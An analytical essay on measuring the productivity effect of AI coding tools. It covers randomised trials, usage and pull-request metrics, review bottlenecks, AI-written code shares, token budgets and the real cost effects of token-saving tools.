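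They then checked for signs of the remaining explanations. If engineers were keener on AI in some weeks, their use of Microsoft's assistant in programs like Word and Outlook should also have predicted more pull requests, but the difference was about 3% at most. If team deadlines explained the pattern, an engineer's Copilot use should have predicted colleagues' pull requests, but those differed by only 1% to 2%. Engineers also didn't seem to be splitting their changes into smaller pull requests, since the biggest increase, 70% in weeks of high use, was in pull requests that touched at least seven files.

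Differences in the kind of task are the hardest explanation to exclude. Copilot offers many of its suggestions automatically as engineers type, so a week of writing new code will produce more interactions than a week of debugging, even if the engineer spends the same hours in the editor. It will probably produce more pull requests as well. Heilman and colleagues checked whether the increase was limited to configuration and documentation files, and found that it was larger without them, at 58%. But they acknowledge that file counts can't detect every shift towards easier work, and that bursts of motivation could also raise both Copilot use and output.

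When they counted days of use instead of interactions, the figure for the highest level rose from 40.5% to 54%. They take the similar pattern as support for their result. But they also describe days of use as largely a proxy for days spent coding, so part of the 54% may reflect more days of coding. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) also counts days of use to study Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and Copilot's command-line agent. It warns that the extra pull requests in weeks of heavier use may partly reflect a change in the work developers take on.

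### Randomising access

If a company chooses at random which developers get a tool, skill, enthusiasm, deadlines and tasks should be about the same on average in both groups. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, where randomly selected developers got access to an AI assistant that suggests code. Across 4,867 developers, those who used the assistant completed about 26% more tasks. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 6% to 46%.

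Some developers who get access to a tool never use it, so researchers must estimate the effect of using the tool from the effect of offering it. Suppose developers without access complete an average of 10 tasks a month, developers with access complete 11.2, and 60% of those with access use the tool. If the tool only affects the people who use it, the extra 1.2 tasks per developer all come from that 60%, who complete an average of 2 extra tasks each, or 20% of the average without access. The experiment provides no evidence of how the tool would have affected the 40% who didn't use it.

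Experiments like this have become harder to run. Heilman and colleagues decided against one because most Microsoft engineers already had Copilot. Taking it away from some of them would have disrupted their work and driven them to other assistants. The experiment would also have measured the harm of losing a tool rather than the benefit of having one.

### METR's trials

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned tasks, rather than people, to allow or forbid the use of AI. In its first trial, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available in the first half of 2025.

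Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, and METR (2026) gives an interval of 2% to 39%. Each developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill can't explain the slowdown. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Cui and colleagues, who studied a simpler tool and a much broader group of developers, and counted completed tasks instead of timing them. The benefit also probably depends on how well someone knows the code. In *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), students adding to an existing program finished a task in 34.9% less time with Copilot and passed more of the automated tests. A developer who has maintained a project for five years needs much less help finding things in it.

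METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) warned that these results were unreliable because developers had kept out of the trial some of the work where AI seemed likely to help most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

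Randomisation made the comparison fair for the tasks developers submitted, but it didn't control which tasks they submitted. Their enthusiasm for AI therefore still affected the result, this time by making AI look less useful. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put some people off. Tasks had also become difficult to time, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR concluded that AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but that the trial was only very weak evidence of how much.

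The newest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem of chosen tasks by giving everyone the same one. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task. Because everyone used AI, it measures the benefit of a better model, not of using AI at all.

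By early December 2026 METR had published no newer randomised comparison of work with and without AI. The 19% slowdown is probably out of date, but nobody has a reliable figure to replace it. Better tools have made the experiment harder to run, because the developers who expect to gain most from AI are the least willing to work without it.

The table shows which explanations could still account for higher output in each kind of comparison, assuming that the AI tool itself does nothing.

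| Other explanation | Different people | The same person's weeks | Randomised access or tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Yes | No | No |
| Lasting enthusiasm | Yes | No | No |
| A busy week | Yes | Only if the hours don't show it | No |
| A burst of motivation | Yes | Yes | No |
| The kind of task | Yes | Yes, in part | No |

The "No" answers in the last column hold only if the sample is large enough and people finish their assigned work. In METR's second trial, one developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

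### Felt speed and measured speed

Many companies ask engineers how much time AI saves them. The answers are also a proxy, and they can be far off. In METR's first trial, the time savings developers believed they had made differed from the measured result by about 40 percentage points. An engineer who has just finished a task with an agent has to guess how long it would have taken without one. *How to Be Wrong* adds that new tools can feel faster because they are new, and that people tend to give the answer they think is expected, particularly if management chose the tool.

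One student in the Copilot experiment felt "4 to 5 times more productive". Going by their measured times, the students worked about 1.5 times as fast with Copilot on average. That student may have gained more than average, and was comparing Copilot with searching on Google, but the gap is still large.

Even an accurate estimate of time saved can overstate the benefit. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked separately how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported value was only 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on how METR worded the question. METR had expected a gap because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing.

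Suppose an engineer used to spend 40 hours a week on product features. With an agent, the engineer spends 36 hours on features, at the same speed as before, and 4 hours building a data dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 56 hours without AI, so the engineer could truthfully report working 1.4 times as fast. But the engineer had never thought the dashboard was worth 20 hours. If it is worth 6 hours of feature work, the value of the week has risen by 5%, from 40 hours of feature work to 42.

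*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) distinguishes three quantities in this example: a speed-up of zero on the old tasks, a 5% gain in value, and a 40% speed-up on the new mix of tasks. A survey about "time saved" will often measure the last of these.

There are other reasons to doubt the size of the gains reported in METR's survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Seven respondents gave at least two answers that put their increase in value at ten times or more. METR could find public results of the work for two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the increase. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. The typical respondent also recalled AI making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR was measuring a slowdown among its open-source developers at that time, although those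 were different people answering a different question.

Still, surveys are easy to run, and they cover work that doesn't produce a pull request. At Honeycomb, managers asked staff to try to double their impact with AI, then relied mostly on what people reported. Emily Nakashima, who leads engineering there, says in LeadDev's *Tokenmaxxing and the search for AI metrics that matter* (2026) that the reports match what she sees in their work, but that relying on them takes a lot of trust. She would like managers to report on their teams as well. METR likewise suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased about gains than the people doing the work. Neither safeguard would help much at a company that rewarded people for reporting large savings.

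### From access to compulsion

Neither Cui and colleagues nor METR forced anyone to use AI. When METR allowed AI on a task, the developer still decided whether to use it and for what. The average benefit of having access to AI depends partly on these decisions, which a usage target overrides.

Suppose an engineer has 20 tasks that each take two hours by hand. An agent would save 30 minutes on each of ten tasks and add 20 minutes to each of the others. If the engineer uses the agent only for the first ten, it saves 5 of the 40 hours, or 12.5%. If the company sees this result and requires agents for every task, the engineer still saves 5 hours on the first ten but loses 3 hours and 20 minutes on the rest. Usage doubles while the saving shrinks to about 4%, which is an example of causal Goodhart.

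Some evidence suggests that developers can tell where AI will help. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the second trial and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted would be substantially shorter with AI, before they knew whether they could use it. Requiring developers to use AI more would mostly add AI use on the other tasks, where the benefit seems smaller. The reanalysis can't correct for the tasks that developers never submitted, but they expected AI to help a great deal with many of those, so they don't need a requirement to use it there.

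Even if the pattern Heilman and colleagues found is entirely causal, it levels off so much after moderate use that a company would gain very little by pushing moderate users to become heavy users.

The best argument for requiring some use of AI tools is that people can misjudge them. METR's first group of developers didn't notice that AI was slowing them down, and someone who has never tried an agent has even less evidence to judge by. An engineer who refuses to use one might benefit considerably after a few weeks of practice. The experiments on access can't show whether this happens, because their estimates come from people who chose to use the tools when they had access. A company could test it by giving everyone the same access, requiring a minimum level of use from randomly chosen teams, and comparing what the teams deliver.

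### What adoption counts are good for

A company that pays for 5,000 licences should know whether 4,500 people use them or 500. Angie Jones, who oversaw AI tools for engineers at the payments company Block, told LeadDev that tracking tokens was helpful while the company was introducing the tools. Once people had clearly adopted them, Jones stopped using the metric because it "did nothing to measure developer productivity".

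Low counts are often the most useful, because they show a company where to ask questions. A team that never opens its agent may need training, or may work on code that the agent handles badly. Some engineers also object to the tools. A staff engineer at a large technology company told LeadDev that some colleagues don't want their job to become managing agents. A dashboard can show that these people aren't using the tools, but someone has to ask them why.

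For these purposes, a weekly user count works better than a token threshold, because a new model can change how many tokens people use and so move them across the threshold. A company also needs the count to interpret an experiment. In the example with 10 and 11.2 tasks, the company can calculate the 20% gain per user only because it knows that 60% of the developers with access used the tool.

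## Code volume and a mandate to double pull requests

Token and active-user counts measure inputs, so a company might hope to learn more by counting what its engineers produce with the tools. Pull requests look harder to inflate than token counts because a colleague normally has to approve a pull request before it merges, while an agent can consume tokens without anyone's approval.

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the outcome using the anonymous company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company set no limits on licences or tokens for Cursor and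 Claude Code, so the researchers regard their results as an upper bound on what other companies could expect.

The company met its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. The company's own metric, which counts only merged pull requests but includes engineers who had none, rose 2.31-fold.

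Between July 2025 and April 2026, the monthly cost of Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. A manager who used token spend as a proxy for output would have greatly overstated the gain, whereas the pull request count was at least closer to the work developers did.

### How much of the increase came from AI

Engineers who took up AI early were already opening far more pull requests than their colleagues, so He et al. compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after they started using AI. They then adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. If a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 28 (up 40%) while those colleagues went from 20 to 22 (up 10%), the ratio would be 1.4/1.1, or about 1.27, which gives an estimated effect of about 27%.

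Their preferred model is

log(pull requests) = a + m + 0.11 × A + 0.025 × log(1 + L)

where a is the developer's usual level and m the effect of the month. A is 1 in months when the developer uses AI and 0 otherwise, and L is the number of lines AI had written for that developer by the end of the previous month. The 0.11 is an immediate gain of about 12%, and the last term grows with use. At the level of use in April 2026, the two terms add up to 0.38, and exp(0.38) is 1.46. The main estimate is therefore that AI led developers to open 1.46 times as many pull requests.

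A factor of 1.43 remains, since 1.46 × 1.43 is 2.09. This part of the increase came mostly in early 2026 and for all developers at once, including those with no recorded AI use. AI could have caused it, for instance through bots that review code or tools missing from the usage records, but so could any other company-wide change. He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the company's throughput by between about 1.5 and 2.09, and that their data can't narrow the range.

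Of the 113 developers with no recorded AI use, 36 opened at least one pull request that the company had labelled as written by AI. Part of the comparison group was therefore using AI too, which suggests that 1.5 is too low. But it could also be too high, because developers who get more done accumulate more AI-written lines, which could inflate the last term. He and colleagues also tried two stricter methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted. These gave average gains of 14% and 18%, compared with 22% from the preferred model on the same basis, and neither of the stricter results was significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think the stricter methods understate a gain that grows with use.

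### Whether the engineers gamed the target

Developers can double their pull requests by splitting each one in two. He and colleagues looked for signs of this but found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. According to their model, AI use raised bug fixes per developer 2.6-fold, new features 2.1-fold, and routine maintenance 1.9-fold. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the increase.

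The line counts are weak evidence of whether engineers split their changes, because agents may write longer code for the same job. An engineer could split a change into two pull requests, each as long as the original. File counts are stronger evidence. Splitting a change usually spreads its files over several pull requests, which would lower the number of files in each, but that number hardly changed.

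The announcement seems to have had little effect. Pull requests across the company rose only about 10% after it, allowing for each developer's use of AI. He and his colleagues argue that a response to pressure would have appeared soon after the email. That isn't certain, because people with a twelve-month deadline may not feel much pressure until it approaches, and the unexplained rise in early 2026 came as the deadline was getting close.

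The growth in bug fixes is the most ambiguous result. Engineers may have been clearing old faults or repairing new ones. In the week after an AI-written pull request merged, its author was about five percentage points more likely than usual to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also about five points more likely to open a new feature there. These authors therefore seem to have been busier in general. The check can't detect faults that a colleague repaired or that were discovered months later.

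### What happened to review

The company also had more developers, so its total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mostly by having AI tools review the code.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one colleague | 89% | 68% |
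| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of unreviewed pull requests grew faster than their share because total volume also rose. For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, there were about 310 by the end. The number that no colleague reviewed rose from about 11 to 99, a ninefold increase, while the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. Engineers were doing more careful reviewing than before, but it covered a much smaller share of the code.

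Waiting times are also easy to misread. The 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge climbed to about 66 hours during 2025, then fell in early 2026 because more pull requests were skipping reviewers, not because reviewers had caught up. Among pull requests that got a written comment from a colleague, the same measure was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the volume rose.

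*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found similar changes elsewhere, examining between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed pull requests with traces of AI less often than those without, by a median of 8 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so it probably comes from a few people who open many pull requests. But human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, including those without traces of AI, as one would expect if reviewers have a fixed amount of attention to spread over more code.

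A pull request count is harder to inflate than a token count only because someone examines each pull request. At this company, the growth in volume weakened that safeguard, so a colleague was less likely to have examined a pull request merged in April 2026 than one merged in early 2025, even if nobody had tried to inflate the count.

### From pull requests to releases

He and his colleagues had no release records, so they could not check whether customers received twice as much software. Demirer and colleagues tracked the work of GitHub developers further toward release. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The figures below show the combined effect of three generations of tools: code completion, agents that work alongside the developer,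 and agents that work on their own.

| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, but total usage of new apps, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues say these apps may be poor or users may need time to discover them, but they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

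A bottleneck can produce this pattern without any wasted or dishonest work. The director's ten engineers merge 240 pull requests a quarter, and their reviewers can handle 280. If agents help the engineers open 480, the team can merge only 280 without cutting corners on review, an increase of 17%. The other 200 wait in a queue, and faster coding would only make it longer. A limit of 280 changes in testing would have the same effect.

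Demirer and colleagues use a softer version, in which extra code can replace a little of the human effort at the next stage. With their estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, and giving code and human effort equal weight for simplicity, the output of a stage is

(½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where 1 is the level before AI for both. If effort stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and ten times the code raises it by 26%. Even unlimited code would add no more than 26%, because the first term can only shrink to zero. That output is then the input to the next stage, where the same formula turns a gain of 26% into one of 10%. The measured gains shrink more slowly than this, presumably in part because agents do some of the work at later stages too.

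The company that doubled its pull requests relieved one bottleneck by automating most of its review. Chen and Stratton found that review held back part of the coding gain in many firms, which suggests that automating it could help. But people still have to decide what to build, and customers still have to want it, so how much automation helps depends on which stage becomes the next bottleneck.

### The share and volume of AI-written code

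In an amended stock-market filing, summarised in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code base in September 2026. It also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

The share depends heavily on what counts as code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It estimated that AI wrote closer to 50% of the lines Anthropic merged at the time, but perhaps closer to 90% of all code that was at all useful, including scripts run once and thrown away.

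Even an exact share of AI-written code would not measure how much more software a company produces. If an engineer used to write 1,000 lines a week and an agent now writes 900 of them, the AI share is 90% and output is unchanged. If the engineer still writes 1,000 lines and an agent adds 9,000, the share is also 90% but output is ten times as high. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code in over 80 million contributions to open-source Python projects. It estimated that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions in the United States, while total output had risen by only 3.6%.

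Anthropic's two figures are also hard to combine. If engineers contribute 45 times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes exactly 90% of it, the remaining 10% is 4.5 times an engineer's entire 2024 output. People are unlikely to be writing that much more by hand. Claude's share would have to be about 98% for human-written code to stay at its 2024 level. That is consistent with "over 90%", but the two figures may also count different things, such as contributions and lines.

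The volume figure has the familiar faults of lines of code, and pull requests at Anthropic may be no easier to compare with those elsewhere. According to Fortune (2026), Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote in January that he had shipped 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. Those 49 pull requests are more than the average developer in the study by He and colleagues opened in a month. Cherny may be extraordinarily productive, but a pull request at Anthropic may also involve less work than one elsewhere.

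METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how fast Anthropic's models are improving, a measure closer to the company's goal. METR's staff had access to internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

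Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports another of Anthropic's measures, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads".

| Figure | What it measures | Period it is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | Share of code contributions that Claude wrote | None |
| 26% | Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | None |
| Over 45 times | Code per engineer per day | 2024 |
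| About 2 times | How fast the models' benchmark results improve | March 2024 to October 2025 |

Code is only one input to AI research, along with computing power, experiments and people's judgement about what to try, so 45 times as much code does not imply that Anthropic's models are improving 45 times as fast. In the formula with an elasticity of 0.25, 45 times the code yields only 1.26 times the output. With an elasticity of 1, where code replaces human effort much more easily, output rises with the square root of the code, to 6.7 times as much. Unless we also know how well code can replace the other inputs, the volume of code is compatible with almost any plausible speed-up.

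The estimate of twofold progress is also a proxy. It comes mainly from an index of benchmark scores that rose 1.9 times as fast as before, and a score that rises twice as fast doesn't necessarily reflect twice as much research. If each further point is harder to gain, even a steady pace requires more work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models, and that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. Still, benchmark scores are much better evidence of progress than code volume, because an engineer can't raise them by merging longer code.

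### Testing the extremal and causal explanations

Extremal Goodhart would mean that more pull requests went with more useful software only until there were too many for people to read. The fall in human review fits this explanation, since by April 2026 about a third of pull requests had no review from a colleague. If the unreviewed changes were bad, the company should have had to revert more of them, but the share of pull requests that reverted earlier ones fell slightly, and developers' own revert shares did not rise when they adopted AI.

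This is evidence against the extremal explanation. Review bots may have caught the faults that people would have found, or the company may have skipped human review mainly for low-risk changes. Human reviewers may also never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts.

But reverts are a fairly narrow proxy for quality. A revert happens only when an engineer notices a fault and chooses to undo the change instead of repairing it, and engineers who have not read the code may take longer to notice. Reverts also miss code that works now but will be hard to change later. He and colleagues therefore treat the steady revert share as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and acknowledge that they had no data on outages or long-term maintenance. A gradual extremal failure is still possible, but nobody has shown that one occurred at this company.

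A purely causal failure also doesn't fit what happened at the company well. If the target had raised the number of pull requests in a way that added nothing, they should have become smaller or more routine, and the count should have jumped when the target was announced, for users and non-users of AI alike. Instead, most of the increase came with AI use, and much of it consisted of features and fixes. The count probably rose largely because developers were doing more work, although none of the checks measures how valuable that work was.

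The results from Demirer and colleagues fit a partial causal failure better. Before AI, a developer who made twice as many commits usually also made more decisions, ran more tests and finished more features, so commits were a reasonable guide to releases. An agent can raise the number of commits without raising the rest in proportion. Estimating releases from commits using the old relationship then overstates the gain, though a 30% increase in releases is well worth having.

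If the company's releases had followed the same pattern, a 2.31-fold rise in merged pull requests would have come with roughly 27% more releases. This is a rough guess because Demirer and colleagues mostly studied public projects, and their data leave out much of the software that businesses buy or build for themselves.

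## Claims of tokens saved

At the company that doubled its pull requests, the monthly cost of Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold. Few companies had budgeted for such increases, and during 2026 many stopped encouraging engineers to use tokens and began encouraging them to save tokens. Developers of token-saving tools now advertise the percentage of tokens their tools remove. That percentage is a proxy for lower cost, but it can be high even when the bill stays the same or rises.

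### Budgets and caps

Angelo (2026) reports in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* that Uber ranked its teams on an internal leaderboard by their total use of AI tools, and spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. Andrew Macdonald, the chief operating officer, found it hard to connect the growing use of Claude Code with more useful features for customers, and said that link "is not there yet."

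By June, Uber had limited employees to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, a spokesperson said in Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Willison (2026) considers this a rational response to overspending, and calculates that an engineer who uses two tools could spend up to $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package for Uber's software engineers in the United States. Most engineers would probably never reach the limit, since the 90th-percentile developer in LinearB's data used only $481 of tokens a month. Those who reach it in Claude Code can switch to Cursor, which has its own limit.

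*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) lists AT&T and Walmart among other large companies capping AI use. In October, *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) reported that the consulting firm had set a monthly limit of $29, although some employees had been spending as much as $1,000. *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) quotes Accenture's denial that it had put "a firm limit" on access, and explains that the $29 is what the firm pays centrally. Anything above that needs authorisation and comes out of a project's budget. This is much less restrictive than a cap, because a project that benefits from heavy use can still pay for it.

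### What RTK and Caveman advertise

Two popular tools save tokens in different places. RTK (Rust Token Killer) reduces what the agent reads. When an agent lists a folder or runs tests, the command's full output normally goes into its context. RTK filters and compresses this output first. The project's page, *RTK*, advertises a 60–90% reduction in token consumption. In its example of a 30-minute session, twenty file reads shrink from 40,000 tokens to 12,000.

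Caveman instructs the agent to reply in terse fragments, without articles or pleasantries, and to leave code unchanged. In April 2026 the project's page, *caveman*, advertised about 75% fewer output tokens with "full technical accuracy". Andrew's *Caveman Review* reports that the project's own benchmark of ten prompts averaged a 65% reduction, and that the project gained over 54,000 GitHub stars in under three weeks.

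These percentages depend on what Caveman is compared with. pantheon-org's *juliusbrussee-caveman* describes a more careful test in the same project, which separates the effect of Caveman from that of asking for short answers. Suppose an answer normally takes 1,000 tokens, 500 if the user asks for brevity, and 400 with Caveman. Caveman saves 60% compared with doing nothing, but only 20% compared with adding "be brief" to the request.

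There is little independent evidence on Caveman. A developer who tried it in daily work reported on the blog of the software company Spatie that it saved tokens, but fewer than expected. In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) tested a compressor called Caveman on seven synthetic texts and found that it removed 22.6% of the tokens without losing any critical details. They describe it as compressing prose that a model has already generated, so the result may not apply to instructions that make the model write less.

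### How a bill adds up

Providers charge different prices for four kinds of tokens: output, cache writes, cache reads and ordinary input. Output is the text that the model generates. Much of an agent's input repeats from one call to the next, so the provider can store the repeated part (a cache write) and reuse it in later calls (a cache read). Providers charge the ordinary input price only for the rest.

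If p is the price of an ordinary input token and q the price of an output token, the bill is

cost = p × uncached input + 1.25p × cache writes + 0.1p × cache reads + q × output

Weinberger and Hozez found that these multipliers, from Anthropic's published prices, reproduced most of their Claude Code bills to within about 1%. Their average run had 117,000 cache-read tokens, 12,000 cache-write tokens and about 715 output tokens. The reads cost as much as 11,700 ordinary input tokens and the writes as much as 15,000, so the writes cost more, though there were about a tenth as many. Over all runs, cache writes made up 44% of the bill, cache reads 35%, output 10% and uncached input 1%. The formula did not account for the other 9%.

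The same number of tokens can therefore lead to very different bills. *The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026) gives the average price of an input token as p × (1 − 0.9h), where p is the uncached price and h is the share of input that comes from the cache, ignoring the extra charge for cache writes. At $5 per million, the invented engineer's 80 million tokens from Monday and Tuesday would cost $400 without caching and about $58 if 95% came from the cache.

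Shortening the context can even increase the cost. The cache only works if the beginning of the text is unchanged. Suppose a tool cuts a 100,000-token context to 80,000 by editing something near the start. Reading the old context from the cache would have cost as much as 10,000 ordinary tokens, while writing the new context to the cache costs as much as 100,000. Each later call saves the equivalent of 2,000 tokens, so the agent needs 45 more calls to break even. RTK avoids this problem by shortening command output before it enters the context.

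### Three percentages for one saving

Suppose an agent session costs $10, of which $2 is for output. A quarter of that output is prose, and the rest is code and commands. A tool like Caveman cuts the prose by 75%.

| Measured against | Cost before | Cost after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | $0.50 | $0.125 | 75% |
| All output | $2.00 | $1.625 | 18.75% |
| The whole session | $10.00 | $9.625 | 3.75% |

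All three percentages describe the same saving of $0.375. If the engineer finds one of the terse replies unclear and asks the agent to explain, and the extra steps cost 5% of the session, the bill rises by $0.50. The session then costs $10.125, more than it would have without the tool. (The example counts only the cost of writing the prose. The agent also sends it again in later calls, so cutting prose early in a long session would save somewhat more.)

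The engineer's time matters more than either amount. Jellyfish's figure for a junior developer's pay works out to about $75 an hour, so $0.375 pays for 18 seconds. An engineer who reads short replies faster may save time worth far more than the tokens, but one who has to puzzle over them may lose time worth more than the tokens saved.

Caveman's page also advertises a tool that cuts about 45% of input tokens "every session". According to pantheon-org, the tool shortens memory files, the standing instructions an agent loads each session. The 45% presumably applies only to the tokens in those files, because they are a small part of what an agent reads.

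### Fewer tokens and a higher bill

Weinberger and Hozez, of the company PointFive, compared ordinary Claude Code with three modified versions. One used RTK. Another used RTK-ML, an experimental build that also ranks search results and compresses them much more aggressively. The third used Headroom, a program that sits between the agent and the provider and changes the requests. They ran 103 tasks on seven code bases with three of Anthropic's models, for a total of about 2,900 runs. In each comparison, the four versions ran in random order, starting from identical copies of the code. Scripts checked the results, and the costs are the amounts the provider billed.

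| Version | Tool output removed | Change in billed cost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTK | 1.3% | −2.7% | −5.6% to −0.1% |
| RTK-ML | 38.4% | +6.8% | +2.8% to +11.3% |
| Headroom | Unknown | +48.4% | +42.3% to +55.0% |

Tool output is the text that commands, searches and tests return to the agent. All four versions completed between 96% and 98% of the tasks, so their success rates did not clearly differ, although their costs did.

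RTK removed far less than the advertised 60–90%, partly because it passes output on unchanged when none of its rules apply. The tasks also produced little output to remove. Runs with Haiku, the smallest of the three models, received only about 2,100 tokens of tool output on average, while the file reads alone take 40,000 tokens in RTK's own example. The experiment may therefore understate what RTK saves in sessions with a lot of output. But in a separate set of 529 long sessions, an earlier build of RTK made no clear difference to cost either. The 2.7% saving is also uncertain, because it was not statistically clear in the tasks set aside to confirm the results.

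RTK-ML removed 38.4% of the tool output, but tool output accounted for only about 3.3% of the cost, so this could directly save about 1.3% of the total. About 75% of the cost came from the agent's fixed instructions and tool descriptions, which none of these programs is meant to shorten.

A saving that small is easy to lose. The average run read 117,000 tokens from the cache over about 4.5 steps, or roughly 26,000 per step. One extra step therefore costs as much as 2,600 ordinary input tokens, not counting the model's output. Weinberger and Hozez estimate that a token of tool output that arrives at the first step costs as much as 1.6 ordinary input tokens, including later cache reads. To offset the cost of one extra step, RTK-ML would have to remove about 1,600 such tokens, most of the tool output in an average Haiku run.

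The agents with RTK-ML took more steps, averaging 4.69 compared with 4.46. They spent less on searching at first, but then repeated more searches and did more diagnosis and testing. The added costs were about four times the initial saving. The agents seem to have gone back for text that the tool had removed, although Weinberger and Hozez call this an observed pattern and not a proven cause. This may not be the whole explanation, because in 87 of 100 tasks run with Haiku, RTK-ML removed less than 0.1% of the tool output, which left hardly anything to go back for.

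The results also depend on the agent. Headroom raised costs by almost half in Claude Code, but lowered estimated costs by about 12% over 40 tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The success rate in Codex stayed the same, though the tasks took more than three times as long. Headroom reported no compressed tokens in those runs, so the saving evidently did not come from compression.

Cost per attempt can mislead too. In a smaller experiment, an agent had one chance to repair each of 29 faults and could not go back for missing information. Compressing its context lowered the cost per attempt by 17%, but the agent repaired two faults instead of five, so each successful repair cost about twice as much. A company that looked only at cost per attempt would have counted this as a saving, though the numbers are too small to establish that compression reduced success.

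### Telling people to stop sooner

A company can also save tokens by asking engineers to accept an agent's work sooner. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) simulated this with one AI model playing an employee and another playing the agent. The employee gave the agent a task, looked at the result, and either accepted it or asked for more work. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, with tests that check each fix. Neither model could see the test results.

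The researchers told some of the simulated employees to prolong the conversation and be hard to satisfy. They told others to get a correct repair at the lowest cost and then stop.

| | Told to use more tokens | Told to economise |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task | 21,100 | 9,400 |
| All tasks solved | 48.8% | 48.2% |
| Easy tasks solved | 62.2% | 66.7% |
| Medium tasks solved | 43.9% | 48.9% |
| Hard tasks solved | 39.8% | 25.0% |

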